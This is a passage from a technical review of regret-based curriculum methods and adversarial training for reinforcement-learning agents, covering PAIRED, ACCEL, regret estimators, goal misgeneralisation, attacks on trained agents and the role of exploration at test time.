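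The researchers tested the agents on hand-drawn mazes that the agents had never seen. PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and another difficult maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a return-minimising designer solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the other maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either.

PAIRED's link to minimax regret depends on the antagonist and the generator cooperating perfectly to find the layout and policy that produce the greatest regret. If each only does its best given what the other is doing, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every layout. This guarantee means little on a maze that both fail, where the estimated regret is zero.

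In practice, PAIRED often does worse than the theory suggests. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces this partly to the difficulty of the generator's task. The generator gets one reward after dozens of placements, while both agents keep changing, and it tends to settle on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing game, it found tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy.

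Remedies for PAIRED's weaknesses included an entropy bonus for the generator and the agents, and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. With these changes, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best methods of the time.

### Replaying and editing layouts

A designer doesn't have to be a trained network. Prioritised level replay generates random layouts and keeps a stock of those from which the agent seems to have most to learn. Jiang and colleagues developed a robust version that chooses at random between two steps:

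- **Search.** The program generates a random layout and runs the agent on it to estimate its regret, but doesn't train the agent. If the estimate is high enough, the layout goes into the stock.
- **Replay.** The program picks a high-scoring layout from the stock, trains the agent on it and updates its score.

The original method also trained the agent on the random layouts used in the search step, which pulls the agent toward policies that do well on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share p of training uses high-regret layouts and the rest uses random ones, then at equilibrium the agent's largest regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the lowest that any policy can achieve, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is one half, the bound is 1, which holds for any agent. If the agent trains only on high-regret layouts, the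 bound is 0.

In the car-racing game, agents were tested on copies of Formula One tracks. The robust version drove these tracks significantly better than the original version did, although it had learned from half as much driving.

Random search becomes less effective as layouts get larger, because interesting ones become rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that edits existing layouts. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After training the agent on a stored layout, it makes a handful of random changes to that layout, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. It then runs the agent on the edited layout without training and stores the layout if the estimated regret is high.

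ACCEL relies on similar layouts having similar regret. One extra block can break this assumption by sealing off the goal, but the program usually has to discard only the bad edit. Small changes can also require very different behaviour. Two mazes may look the same from the agent's starting position while one needs a left turn and the other a right, which pushes the agent to look around instead of memorising a route.

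The researchers tested ACCEL's agents on mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than those in training. The agents reached the goal in 53 per cent of episodes, compared with 25 per cent for robust prioritised level replay, and the other methods failed.

The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, while Jiang and colleagues' agents had learned an approximate right-hand rule. A strict wall-follower can get stuck circling a free-standing pillar, but these agents may have learned exceptions to the rule, since their training mazes could contain pillars. A tester could check this by starting them next to one.

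### Estimating regret from the agent's own runs

Without an antagonist, the program has to estimate regret from the agent's own behaviour. Many estimates use a value network, which learns alongside the policy to predict the agent's future return from its current position. Let V be this prediction.

- **Positive value loss** measures how much better the agent did than V predicted. It counts a shortfall as zero and averages the result over the steps of the run.
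- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** takes the highest return that the agent has ever had on the layout and subtracts V, again averaged over the run.
- **Maximised negative advantage (MNA)**, which Mead and colleagues introduced, measures how far the agent fell short of the best return that V suggested along the way. It is zero for any layout that the agent has never solved.
- **Learnability** is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the layout. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use it instead of regret, because it is highest for layouts that the agent solves about half the time.

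A simplified case shows how these scores can go wrong. Suppose that the goal is worth 1 and there is no discounting. The agent sees only nearby cells, so the value network can't tell the mazes apart and predicts 0.8 at every step in all of them. If each score looks ahead to the end of the run, its expected value is:

| Success rate on a solvable layout | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
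| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Positive value loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

Positive value loss ranks these layouts in exactly the wrong order, because the agent's return exceeds the predicted value only when the agent succeeds. MaxMC can't tell apart the layouts that the agent has solved at least once. Better predictions would help both. If V equalled the true success rate throughout, MaxMC would equal the true regret on every layout the agent had solved, and positive value loss would equal learnability.

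Rutherford and colleagues found similar errors in a robot navigation simulator. They ran a trained agent on 2,500 layouts, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability but also gave high scores to layouts the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent's limited view led to poor value predictions.

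They also tried choosing layouts by failure rate, 1 − p, from only those they knew to be solvable. This comes close to using the true regret, and it worked about as well as choosing by learnability. When they allowed unsolvable layouts, the same rule performed poorly because it kept choosing them.

For layout attacks, the last column of the table matters most. A solvable layout on which the agent always fails has the largest possible regret, but all four scores rate it the same as a layout whose goal is walled off. PAIRED's antagonist can reveal the difference if it solves the layout, and in a plain maze a shortest-path program can check whether a route exists. Otherwise, the layout designer will overlook the layout until the agent solves it by chance or has learned enough from easier ones to solve it sometimes.

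### Newer ways of choosing layouts

Recent methods change either the score or the way the program builds layouts. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's editing loop but adds another signal to positive value loss. It trains a network to predict what will happen after each action and gives a higher score to layouts where the predictions are poor. This can raise the score of a layout that the agent never solves, but it can also raise the score of an unfamiliar layout whose goal is sealed off. *TRACED* also favours layouts that seem to help the agent elsewhere. It judges this by whether the estimated regret of other layouts falls after the agent trains on a given layout.

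On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED's mean success rate after 10,000 updates was 22 per cent higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and its training took about 6 per cent longer. Its median success rate was also higher than ACCEL's after 20,000 updates.

Mead and colleagues returned to a trained generator but made its task easier. Their method, dynamic environment generation, builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. The generator therefore gets a reward soon after each placement, and irrelevant placements in unseen corners don't confuse its learning. The agent's random actions also make the mazes more varied by taking it along different routes.

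The researchers tested the method on unseen mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The method outperformed the replay and editing methods, by a larger margin when the training mazes measured 17 by 17 or 21 by 21 cells instead of 13 by 13. In larger mazes, random search seldom finds a layout where the key is necessary. But training takes about four times as long. Better scoring also helped without the new generator. Prioritised level replay was the strongest of the other methods on the 13 by 13 key mazes when it used MNA, but it did extremely poorly with positive value loss or MaxMC.

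PACE does without an estimate of regret altogether. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a layout by how much the network's weights change when the agent trains on it. Let w be the weights and α the size of the training step. For a small step, the agent's return on the layout rises by approximately

∇U · (w_new − w_old),

where ∇U is the gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the step follows the gradient exactly, then w_new − w_old = α∇U, so the improvement is about ‖w_new − w_old‖²/α. The program therefore makes a trial update for each layout, measures the change and discards the update.

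The researchers describe this derivation as a motivation for the method, because their training algorithm doesn't take such simple steps. A large change also doesn't necessarily mean real progress, because the program estimates the gradient from a limited number of runs, and noise in that estimate makes the squared change larger on average.

On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE achieved an interquartile mean success rate of 96.4 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for the next best method. (The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.) PACE also solved 72.3 per cent of 51 by 51 mazes. ACCEL's earlier 53 per cent isn't directly comparable, because the training mazes and step limits were different. The comparison didn't include dynamic environment generation or selection by learnability. Because PACE's designer doesn't maximise regret, the minimax regret guarantee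 doesn't apply to it, even at equilibrium.

### A method with a convergence proof

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, and nobody has proved that it does. Two networks that train against each other may go round in circles, each undoing the other's progress. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid part of this problem by replacing the generator with a list of probabilities, y, over a fixed stock of layouts:

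min over x of max over y of [Σ yᵢ × Regret(πₓ, θᵢ) + αH(y)].

Here x is the agent's weights, H(y) is the entropy of the designer's probabilities, and α sets how much entropy counts. The entropy term stops the designer from putting all its probability on one layout. It also gives the designer a single best response to each policy, and that response changes gradually as the policy changes. The designer learns much faster than the agent, so it can stay close to its best response.

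They prove that, at some point in training, the agent comes as close as desired to a first-order equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the designer can gain noticeably by making a small change. This is weaker than the equilibrium in the original theory, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent solves every solvable layout. The agent may be stuck with a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would solve more layouts.

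The proof also requires the agent to keep some randomness by giving every action a probability of at least ζ, so it doesn't cover fully deterministic policies. For small ζ, the bound on the number of training steps grows in proportion to 1/ζ⁶, so halving ζ multiplies the bound by about 64.

The practical version, called NCC, differs from the one in the proof because it uses a more complicated training algorithm and usually replaces low-scoring layouts with new ones. It outperformed earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In mazes, where a program can calculate the true regret, NCC improved the success rate on unseen layouts. Its largest gain was in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks with varying rules, but only when it used learnability, for which Monette and colleagues have no convergence proof.

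### Random in training, deterministic in use

Whether an equilibrium policy has to be random depends on the family of layouts. If every success earns the same return and some deterministic policy solves every solvable layout, that policy has zero regret, so the agent doesn't need randomness. If the agent has one try at finding the right door in a row of identical ones, it needs to choose each with equal probability. Monette and colleagues point out that the original analysis of PAIRED assumes the agent chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas the network PAIRED trains samples its actions.

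Deploying an agent that always takes its most probable action can therefore remove the protection that training provided. In the five-layout example, the equilibrium agent chooses evenly among the five rivals and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every layout. If a slight imbalance in training makes one rival the most probable, the deterministic version always chooses it and fails every time on one layout. Its largest regret rises from 20 to 100.

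In a deterministic layout with a step limit, the deterministic agent must succeed if its random version is reliable enough. The deterministic agent always follows the same run, which the random agent follows with some probability m. If that run ended in failure, the random agent would fail at least that often, so a failure rate below m proves that the deterministic agent succeeds. When the top action has a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, m is about 0.37, so even a random agent that fails in a third of its runs passes this test. When the top action has a probability of 0.9, m is about 0.00003, and the test is almost useless. An entropy bonus, such as the one Mediratta and colleagues added to PAIRED, pushes policies toward the second case.

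If the agent were deterministic during training, it would either always succeed or always fail in a given deterministic layout, so p would be 1 or 0 and learnability would be zero everywhere. The designer could no longer tell which layouts were nearly within the agent's reach. Developers therefore have good reason to train with random actions, but they then need to search again for bad layouts, this time testing the deterministic version they intend to deploy.

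## How much vulnerability remains after adversarial training

Training against a layout designer makes agents fail less often, but researchers who attack a trained agent again usually find further failures. Often the designer never produced the layouts that cause these failures, or scored them too low to use. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled how rare those layouts were.

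### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can fail on a layout even though it navigates perfectly. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. An attacker can then make it fail by moving the cheese elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new layouts but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that happened to fit the training layouts.

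Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared how well two kinds of training prevent an agent from learning a proxy goal instead of the true one. In their theory, a layout is harmless if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is revealing ("distinguishing" in the paper) if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than a threshold C short of the best true return.

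The first theorem is about training for average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of revealing layouts in training and β their share in use. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best return in use. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on harmless layouts and at most 1 on revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α and ε at 0.01, β at 0.95 and C at 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.76 in use.

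The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any distribution of layouts from the same family. The proof takes two steps:

1. The designer could have chosen the distribution that the agent meets in use, so the agent's average regret there can't exceed its largest regret.
2. The agent sees the whole layout, so a single policy can be best on every layout. The smallest possible largest regret is therefore 0, and the agent's regret in use is at most ε.

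The theorem also covers an attacker who picks a single layout, because a distribution can put all its probability on one layout. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, without discounting, and ε is 0.05. The agent then fails at most 5 per cent of the time on any solvable layout. If the agent and the layout are both deterministic, every run on that layout has the same outcome, so a failure rate of at most 5 per cent means the agent never fails there.

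This guarantee requires a designer that is good at finding failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the agent is within ε of its best response and the designer is within δ of its own, the bound on the largest regret becomes ε + δ. If the designer never finds the layouts where the agent fails, δ can be close to 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The developer must also be able to create layouts that expose the agent's failures and reward the right behaviour in them.

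### Three grid worlds

They tested the theory in three families of mazes:

| Family | True goal | Proxy goal | Harmless layouts | Revealing layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

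The agents had no memory, but they saw the whole 15 by 15 grid, so they didn't need memory or test-time exploration to find the cheese. A lack of either therefore can't explain their failures.

The researchers varied the share of revealing layouts in the training distribution from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested the agents only on revealing layouts. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate was the highest return achieved on the layout minus the agent's latest average return. The other replaced the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a separate program calculated from the map.

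In the corner mazes, about 10 per cent of training layouts had to be revealing before agents trained with domain randomisation reliably went for the cheese. All the regret-based methods needed only 1 per cent, and some needed less. In the dish task, domain randomisation also needed only 1 per cent, so the share required varies a lot from task to task. Training for much longer lowered that share only slightly.

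The regret-based methods did better because they trained on revealing layouts more often than these occurred in the underlying distribution. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on such a layout, so the designer keeps the layout for further training. But prioritised level replay can't replay a layout it has never drawn, and as revealing layouts became rarer, every method eventually failed except the strongest, ACCEL with the true maximum return. It worked in all three families at every nonzero share of revealing layouts tested.

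In these experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a harmless layout into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original distribution contained no revealing layouts. A developer who doesn't know what the proxy goal might be therefore has reason to let the designer change as much of the layout as possible.

Average scores can hide weaknesses that an attacker could still exploit. The researchers tested the mouse with the cheese in 122 different places in one corner maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. The mouse found the cheese in more of these places with better training methods and with larger shares of revealing layouts in training. An attacker who can only move the cheese would choose a place where the mouse still fails to find it.

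### When regret estimates make training worse

In the keys-and-chests mazes, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate relies on the agent having once done well on a layout, perhaps by luck, and lucky runs are rare when there are ten keys but only three chests.

Suppose each chest is worth 1. In a revealing layout, the agent could open three chests, but it has never opened more than one and averages 0.9, so its estimated regret is 0.1, while its true regret is 2.1. In a harmless layout with ten chests, the agent has opened as many as three and averages 2, so its estimated regret is 1. The designer therefore keeps the harmless layout and discards the revealing one.

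ACCEL then makes the error worse by filling its stock with edited copies of the layouts it wrongly selected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this ability to edit layouts is why the inaccurate regret estimate harmed ACCEL even more than it harmed prioritised level replay. ACCEL handled the same mazes well when it calculated regret from the true maximum return, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the aim of minimising regret.

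### Onions and dishes on the counters

Wang and Liu's kitchen experiments tested a defence against a much weaker designer, which could make at most three changes before the game began, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The cooks also failed in a different way. They stopped cooking competently in unfamiliar kitchens, rather than pursuing a wrong goal.

Wang and Liu chose the placements with a score that predicts how much a change would disturb the agent's usual actions:

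J = Σₜ ∂π(aₜ\* | sₜ)/∂s · (s₀ − ŝ₀)

Here s₀ is the normal starting kitchen, ŝ₀ is the altered one, and aₜ\* is the action the agent rates most probable at step t of a normal game. The derivative estimates how the probability of that action depends on the contents of the kitchen, so a high J means the change should make the agent's usual actions less likely. The program scores each possible placement separately, leaves out those that often occur in normal play, and combines the highest-scoring ones. It doesn't have to play any games in an altered kitchen.

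This makes the search fast but approximate. The search assumes that the agent would otherwise have played the same game and that the object stays where the designer put it. It may also underrate placements that work against a nearly deterministic agent. When the top action has probability close to 1, the derivative is close to 0, even if placing a whole onion would change the agent's choice.

Further training in the altered kitchens is one defence, but it can stall if the agent never serves a soup. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that led to reward, and such an agent has none to strengthen. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore has two stages.

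In the first stage, the agent learns by imitation. In the normal kitchen, it copies its own earlier behaviour so that it keeps its skills. In altered kitchens, it learns to act roughly as it would have without the extra objects. The targets in altered kitchens are deliberately less certain, so that the agent doesn't learn to ignore the objects altogether. For example, action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.81 and 0.19. In the second stage, the agent returns to reinforcement learning in a mix of the normal kitchen, five kitchens from the attack and five with random placements.

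The table shows average returns for agents that learned by playing both cooks. In each pair, the first number is for agents that had extra training without the defence, and the second is for agents that had the defence.

| Kitchen | No changes | Random placements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 → 373 | 88 → 270 | 37 → 197 |
| Cross | 400 → 460 | 36 → 279 | 5 → 196 |
| Double Rings | 325 → 373 | 54 → 190 | 39 → 138 |
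| Double Counters | 305 → 353 | 30 → 181 | 9 → 99 |
| Matrix | 321 → 336 | 47 → 209 | 11 → 108 |
| Clear Division | 550 → 612 | 24 → 365 | 5 → 248 |

The attack reduced the agents' normal return by 88 to 99 per cent without the defence and by 47 to 72 per cent with it. The improvement is probably real rather than a side effect of how the attack uses derivatives, because the defended agents also did far better than the undefended ones with random placements, which don't depend on derivatives. The random placements also show that altered kitchens usually leave plenty of room to cook, so the undefended agents' low scores were mostly due to their policies.

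A simpler defence did nearly as well against the attack. Wang and Liu trained other agents from the start on the same mixture of kitchens. Under attack, these agents scored higher than the defended ones in Coordination Ring (221) and Double Rings (154), about the same in Matrix, and much lower in Cross and Clear Division. They also scored lower in all six unaltered kitchens. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from training in varied kitchens, while the imitation stage seems mainly to help the agent keep its ordinary skills.

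Wang and Liu don't specify whether they recomputed the placements for the defended agents. If they reused the original ones, some of the test kitchens had already appeared in training, and a new attack might reduce the returns further. Even in the reported results, the attack did more damage in every kitchen than random placements did.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Better estimates of regret would have helped in the keys-and-chests mazes, where the agent saw everything. But if the agent sees only part of the layout, even exact regret can lead to regret stagnation, where the designer keeps choosing layouts on which the agent can't improve. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze.

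The agent has to turn left or right at the junction without knowing which side the goal is on. It earns 1 if it chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The best it can do is toss a coin, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 on both versions of the maze. The designer can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret on these cannot exceed 0.9, even for an agent that doesn't move.

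A designer that maximises regret therefore always chooses T-mazes. An agent that turns left or right with equal probability in those mazes has minimised its worst-case regret, so by that standard its training is complete, even if an attacker could defeat it with any ordinary maze.

To check that this happens in practice, the researchers gave prioritised level replay the exact regret. It trained almost exclusively on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary ones. In another test, the designer could blindfold the agent, and it did so in nearly every training maze. (These agents nevertheless solved many test mazes with their sight restored.)

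A third test had 64 levers, only one of them correct. The designer could show the agent which lever to pull or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. Agents trained on exact regret learned to guess, which succeeds about 1.5 per cent of the time. They kept guessing even when shown the answer, because they had almost never trained on such cases.

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which trains in rounds:

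1. The agent and the designer play the usual regret game until training has roughly settled.
2. The program fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the layouts from that round.
3. The designer moves on to layouts that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the game starts again.

The researchers prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the agent's largest regret overall stays as low as possible. Its largest regret on the remaining layouts never rises from one round to the next, and it may fall. With ReMiDi, the lever-pulling agent still guessed when it could not see the answer, and it always pulled the correct lever when it could. A simulated four-legged robot learned nothing useful under exact regret, with a return of −50, but reached 257 with ReMiDi.

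The method needs to know which situations could have arisen in earlier layouts. The researchers could calculate this in their small environments, but it is hard to do in general. They also designed their tests to produce stagnation, and acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing regret estimates are inaccurate, so designers don't concentrate on the highest-regret layouts as much as the theory implies. Stagnation may therefore become more common as the estimates improve.

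The entropy term in the later method by Monette and colleagues can reduce stagnation. At a weight of 0.1, their formula makes a layout with a regret of 1 only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a regret of 0.9. At a weight of 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and stagnation returns.

Choosing layouts by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, doesn't reliably avoid stagnation either. An agent that picks a side at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

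### Scores that favour layouts the agent has mastered

Most training programs don't come close to measuring exact regret. Rutherford and colleagues found that two common scores used to estimate it track learnability poorly and can favour layouts the agent already solves. Agents described as trained on high regret may therefore have spent much of their training on layouts that taught them little.

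Sampling for Learnability regularly tests the agent on several thousand random layouts and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a layout. By default, half of each training batch comes from the kept layouts and half from new random ones. The random half gives some protection against getting stuck on T-mazes.

Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a stricter test of robustness. They generate 10,000 random solvable layouts, run the agent ten times on each, and select the layouts where that agent did worst, such as the bottom 1 per cent. They then rerun the agent on those layouts and report the new success rate. Researchers usually test agents on a few hand-drawn mazes, which may miss an agent's weak points.

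The second set of runs corrects for chance failures. An agent that succeeds half the time on every layout would still fail all ten runs on about 10 of the 10,000 layouts. Without new runs, those layouts would wrongly appear impossible for it.

The stricter test changed how the methods compared. In a standard maze benchmark, most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn mazes, but Sampling for Learnability did significantly better on the worst layouts. In the robot navigation simulator, all methods had similar average success over the whole sample but differed on the worst layouts.

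The test is still much weaker than an attack, because it finds only failures that turn up in a random sample.

In response to these findings, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability as its score, and Monette and colleagues extend learnability to tasks without a clear success or failure by using the variance of the agent's returns. This variance equals p(1 − p) when returns are either 0 or 1.

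Others point to the layouts that learnability leaves out. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the learnability score is zero for hard but solvable cases where the agent currently always fails, and proposes training a classifier to estimate which cases are solvable. Mead and colleagues found that Sampling for Learnability did poorly in mazes with a key and a locked door. They suggest that a run's final result may not provide enough information when a small group of layouts requires an extra skill.

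Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, still use an older score, positive value loss, but only in the second stage of training. In the first stage, their program follows random paths from easier layouts to harder ones, moving on when the agent has mastered each layout. They report better robustness than ACCEL, so a good ordering of layouts may partly make up for a poor score.

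### Attacking the agent again

Tests of a defended agent should use a designer that has studied the defended version. The most thorough tests of this kind come from games, but the attacker there is an opposing player that can react throughout the game, so the results don't show how often a fixed layout would succeed.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against simulated robots that play simple sports. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while an adversarial one won 86 per cent without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in positions that confused the runner. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time.

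The runner sampled its actions randomly, but this alone didn't protect it. Further training against the adversarial blocker protected it from that blocker, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new one that beat the retrained runner. The new blocker won by physically getting in the way, which is closer to what a blocker should do. They take this as a sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attacks.

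The results in Go are less encouraging. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo, a superhuman Go program with a known weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones:

| Defence | Result of a new attack |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | The original attacker's win rate fell to 0, then rose to 92 per cent after it had more training |
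| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A new attacker won 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute |
| A different type of neural network | The ring attack still worked |

In the nine-round defence, each version of KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained against. A developer who tested only against that attacker would have thought the problem nearly solved. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one that people could easily defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings of stones without learning how to handle rings in general.

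Agents trained against layout designers have had fewer tests of this kind. Uesato and colleagues ran a new guided search on the racing agents they had trained on sharper turns and still found crashes quickly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents on new layouts from a fixed generator, and Rutherford and colleagues tested theirs on the worst layouts in a random sample. Neither test used a designer to search for layouts where the finished agent fails.

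If a family of layouts is small and both the environment and the agent are deterministic, a developer can test every layout before an attacker can exploit one, rather than search for weaknesses. Suppose a kitchen has 20 empty counters, and the designer may put an onion or a dish on up to three of them. There are 9,920 ways to do this, and one game in each altered kitchen shows exactly how the agent performs there. At 800 steps a game, that takes about 8 million steps, fewer than the 10 million that Wang and Liu used to train each agent. If the agent samples its actions, 100 games per kitchen would take about 800 million steps and would still give only estimates of its performance.

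## Exploration in training and at test time

An agent will eventually meet a layout where its policy fails, however many layouts a designer generates during training. A deterministic agent without memory then repeats its mistake, while an agent that notices the failure and tries something else may still reach the goal. Exploration during training can also help, by showing the agent more situations to learn from, but an agent that explored a great deal in training may not explore at all at test time.

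### Uncertainty about a layout in full view

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training for reward teaches it to rely on maps. The map of a new zoo also shows where the otters are, but if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

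The robot's camera misses nothing in the new zoo. The robot just hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read this one, so several readings remain possible. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the agent, and "epistemic" means that more training data could have revealed the hidden part. Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability, given that experience, that M is the true environment. (M is a whole family of layouts and the rules that govern them.) At the start of each episode, chance draws one M from this distribution. The agent acts in it until the episode ends, without knowing which M it is. The agent's expected return after training is then

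J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

provided that the initial beliefs about M were right.

Because M stays fixed, early events in an episode are evidence about it. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to be random, as in Singh and colleagues' example of two identical-looking states. But J is an average over the agent's uncertainty, and a layout designer doesn't draw from P(M | D), so the best policy by this measure can still always fail on some layouts.

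### When the usually optimal policy is a bad one

One might hope that a policy which is optimal in nearly every environment the agent considers possible would also do well on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it may not. Suppose two environments fit the training data. In both, staying put earns 0. In environment A, which has probability 1 − ε, switching earns 1 every time, and in environment B it loses c. Always switching is deterministic and is optimal with probability 1 − ε, yet its expected return is

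J = [1 − (c + 1)ε] / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and c = 199, this comes to −100. With c = 1,999 it is −1,900, and it has no lower bound. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step loses half as much.

However, always staying put is also deterministic, and it earns 0. The mistake was to judge the policy by how often it is optimal, without considering how much it loses when it isn't. The result also depends on very large losses. If every return lies between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal with probability 1 − ε has an average return at most ε below the best possible.

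In a variant, A and B are equally likely and the agent has two risky actions. One earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, and the other does the reverse. Without memory, the agent should stay put, although that is the wrong choice in both environments. With memory, it can try one risky action, see the reward, and then take whichever action earns 1 on every later step. The first try loses half a point on average.

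### Guessing again

Ghosh and colleagues tested the theory on a task where the agent picks one of ten labels for a picture of a piece of clothing. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either chose the correct label at once or repeated the same wrong one until the episode ended. Training had given it no incentive to try other labels, since an agent that knows the right label for every training picture never needs a second guess.

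Suppose the agent gives a new picture a 64 per cent chance of being a T-shirt, 16 per cent each for a shirt and a dress, and 4 per cent for a coat. If there is no limit on guesses, the best policy without memory picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance, which is 4/9 for the T-shirt, 2/9 each for the shirt and the dress, and 1/9 for the coat. The table shows the expected number of wrong guesses under the limit of 20 guesses if the agent's percentages are accurate. The last column shows what happens if a designer picks a coat that looks like this.

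| Policy | Average | If it is a coat |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top label | 7.2 | 20 |
| Top label first, then any of the ten at random | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Square-root rule, no memory | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Process of elimination, from most to least likely | 0.6 | 3 |

Process of elimination is deterministic and is best in both columns. It is also test-time exploration in the strict sense, because each wrong guess rules out a label. In the experiment, agents using the second and fourth policies did as well as the original agent in training and better on new pictures.

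### Why added noise is not enough

Randomness helps an agent without memory, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding it everywhere, with an entropy bonus or a fixed share of random actions, can fail almost completely. For example, a path might fork 20 times, with the goal at either the far left or the far right of the last row and a return to the start after each miss. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so each attempt succeeds with probability one half. If the agent also goes the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each of the other 19 forks, its chance of success per attempt falls to about 7 per cent. A deterministic policy without memory fails forever in one of the two cases. The agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain, which a general bonus doesn't ensure.

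Experiments on real networks also give mixed results. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games with the training algorithm PPO. Keshari then tested each network twice on the same unseen levels, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most probable action. The table compares both results with those of an agent that presses buttons at random.

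| Game | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
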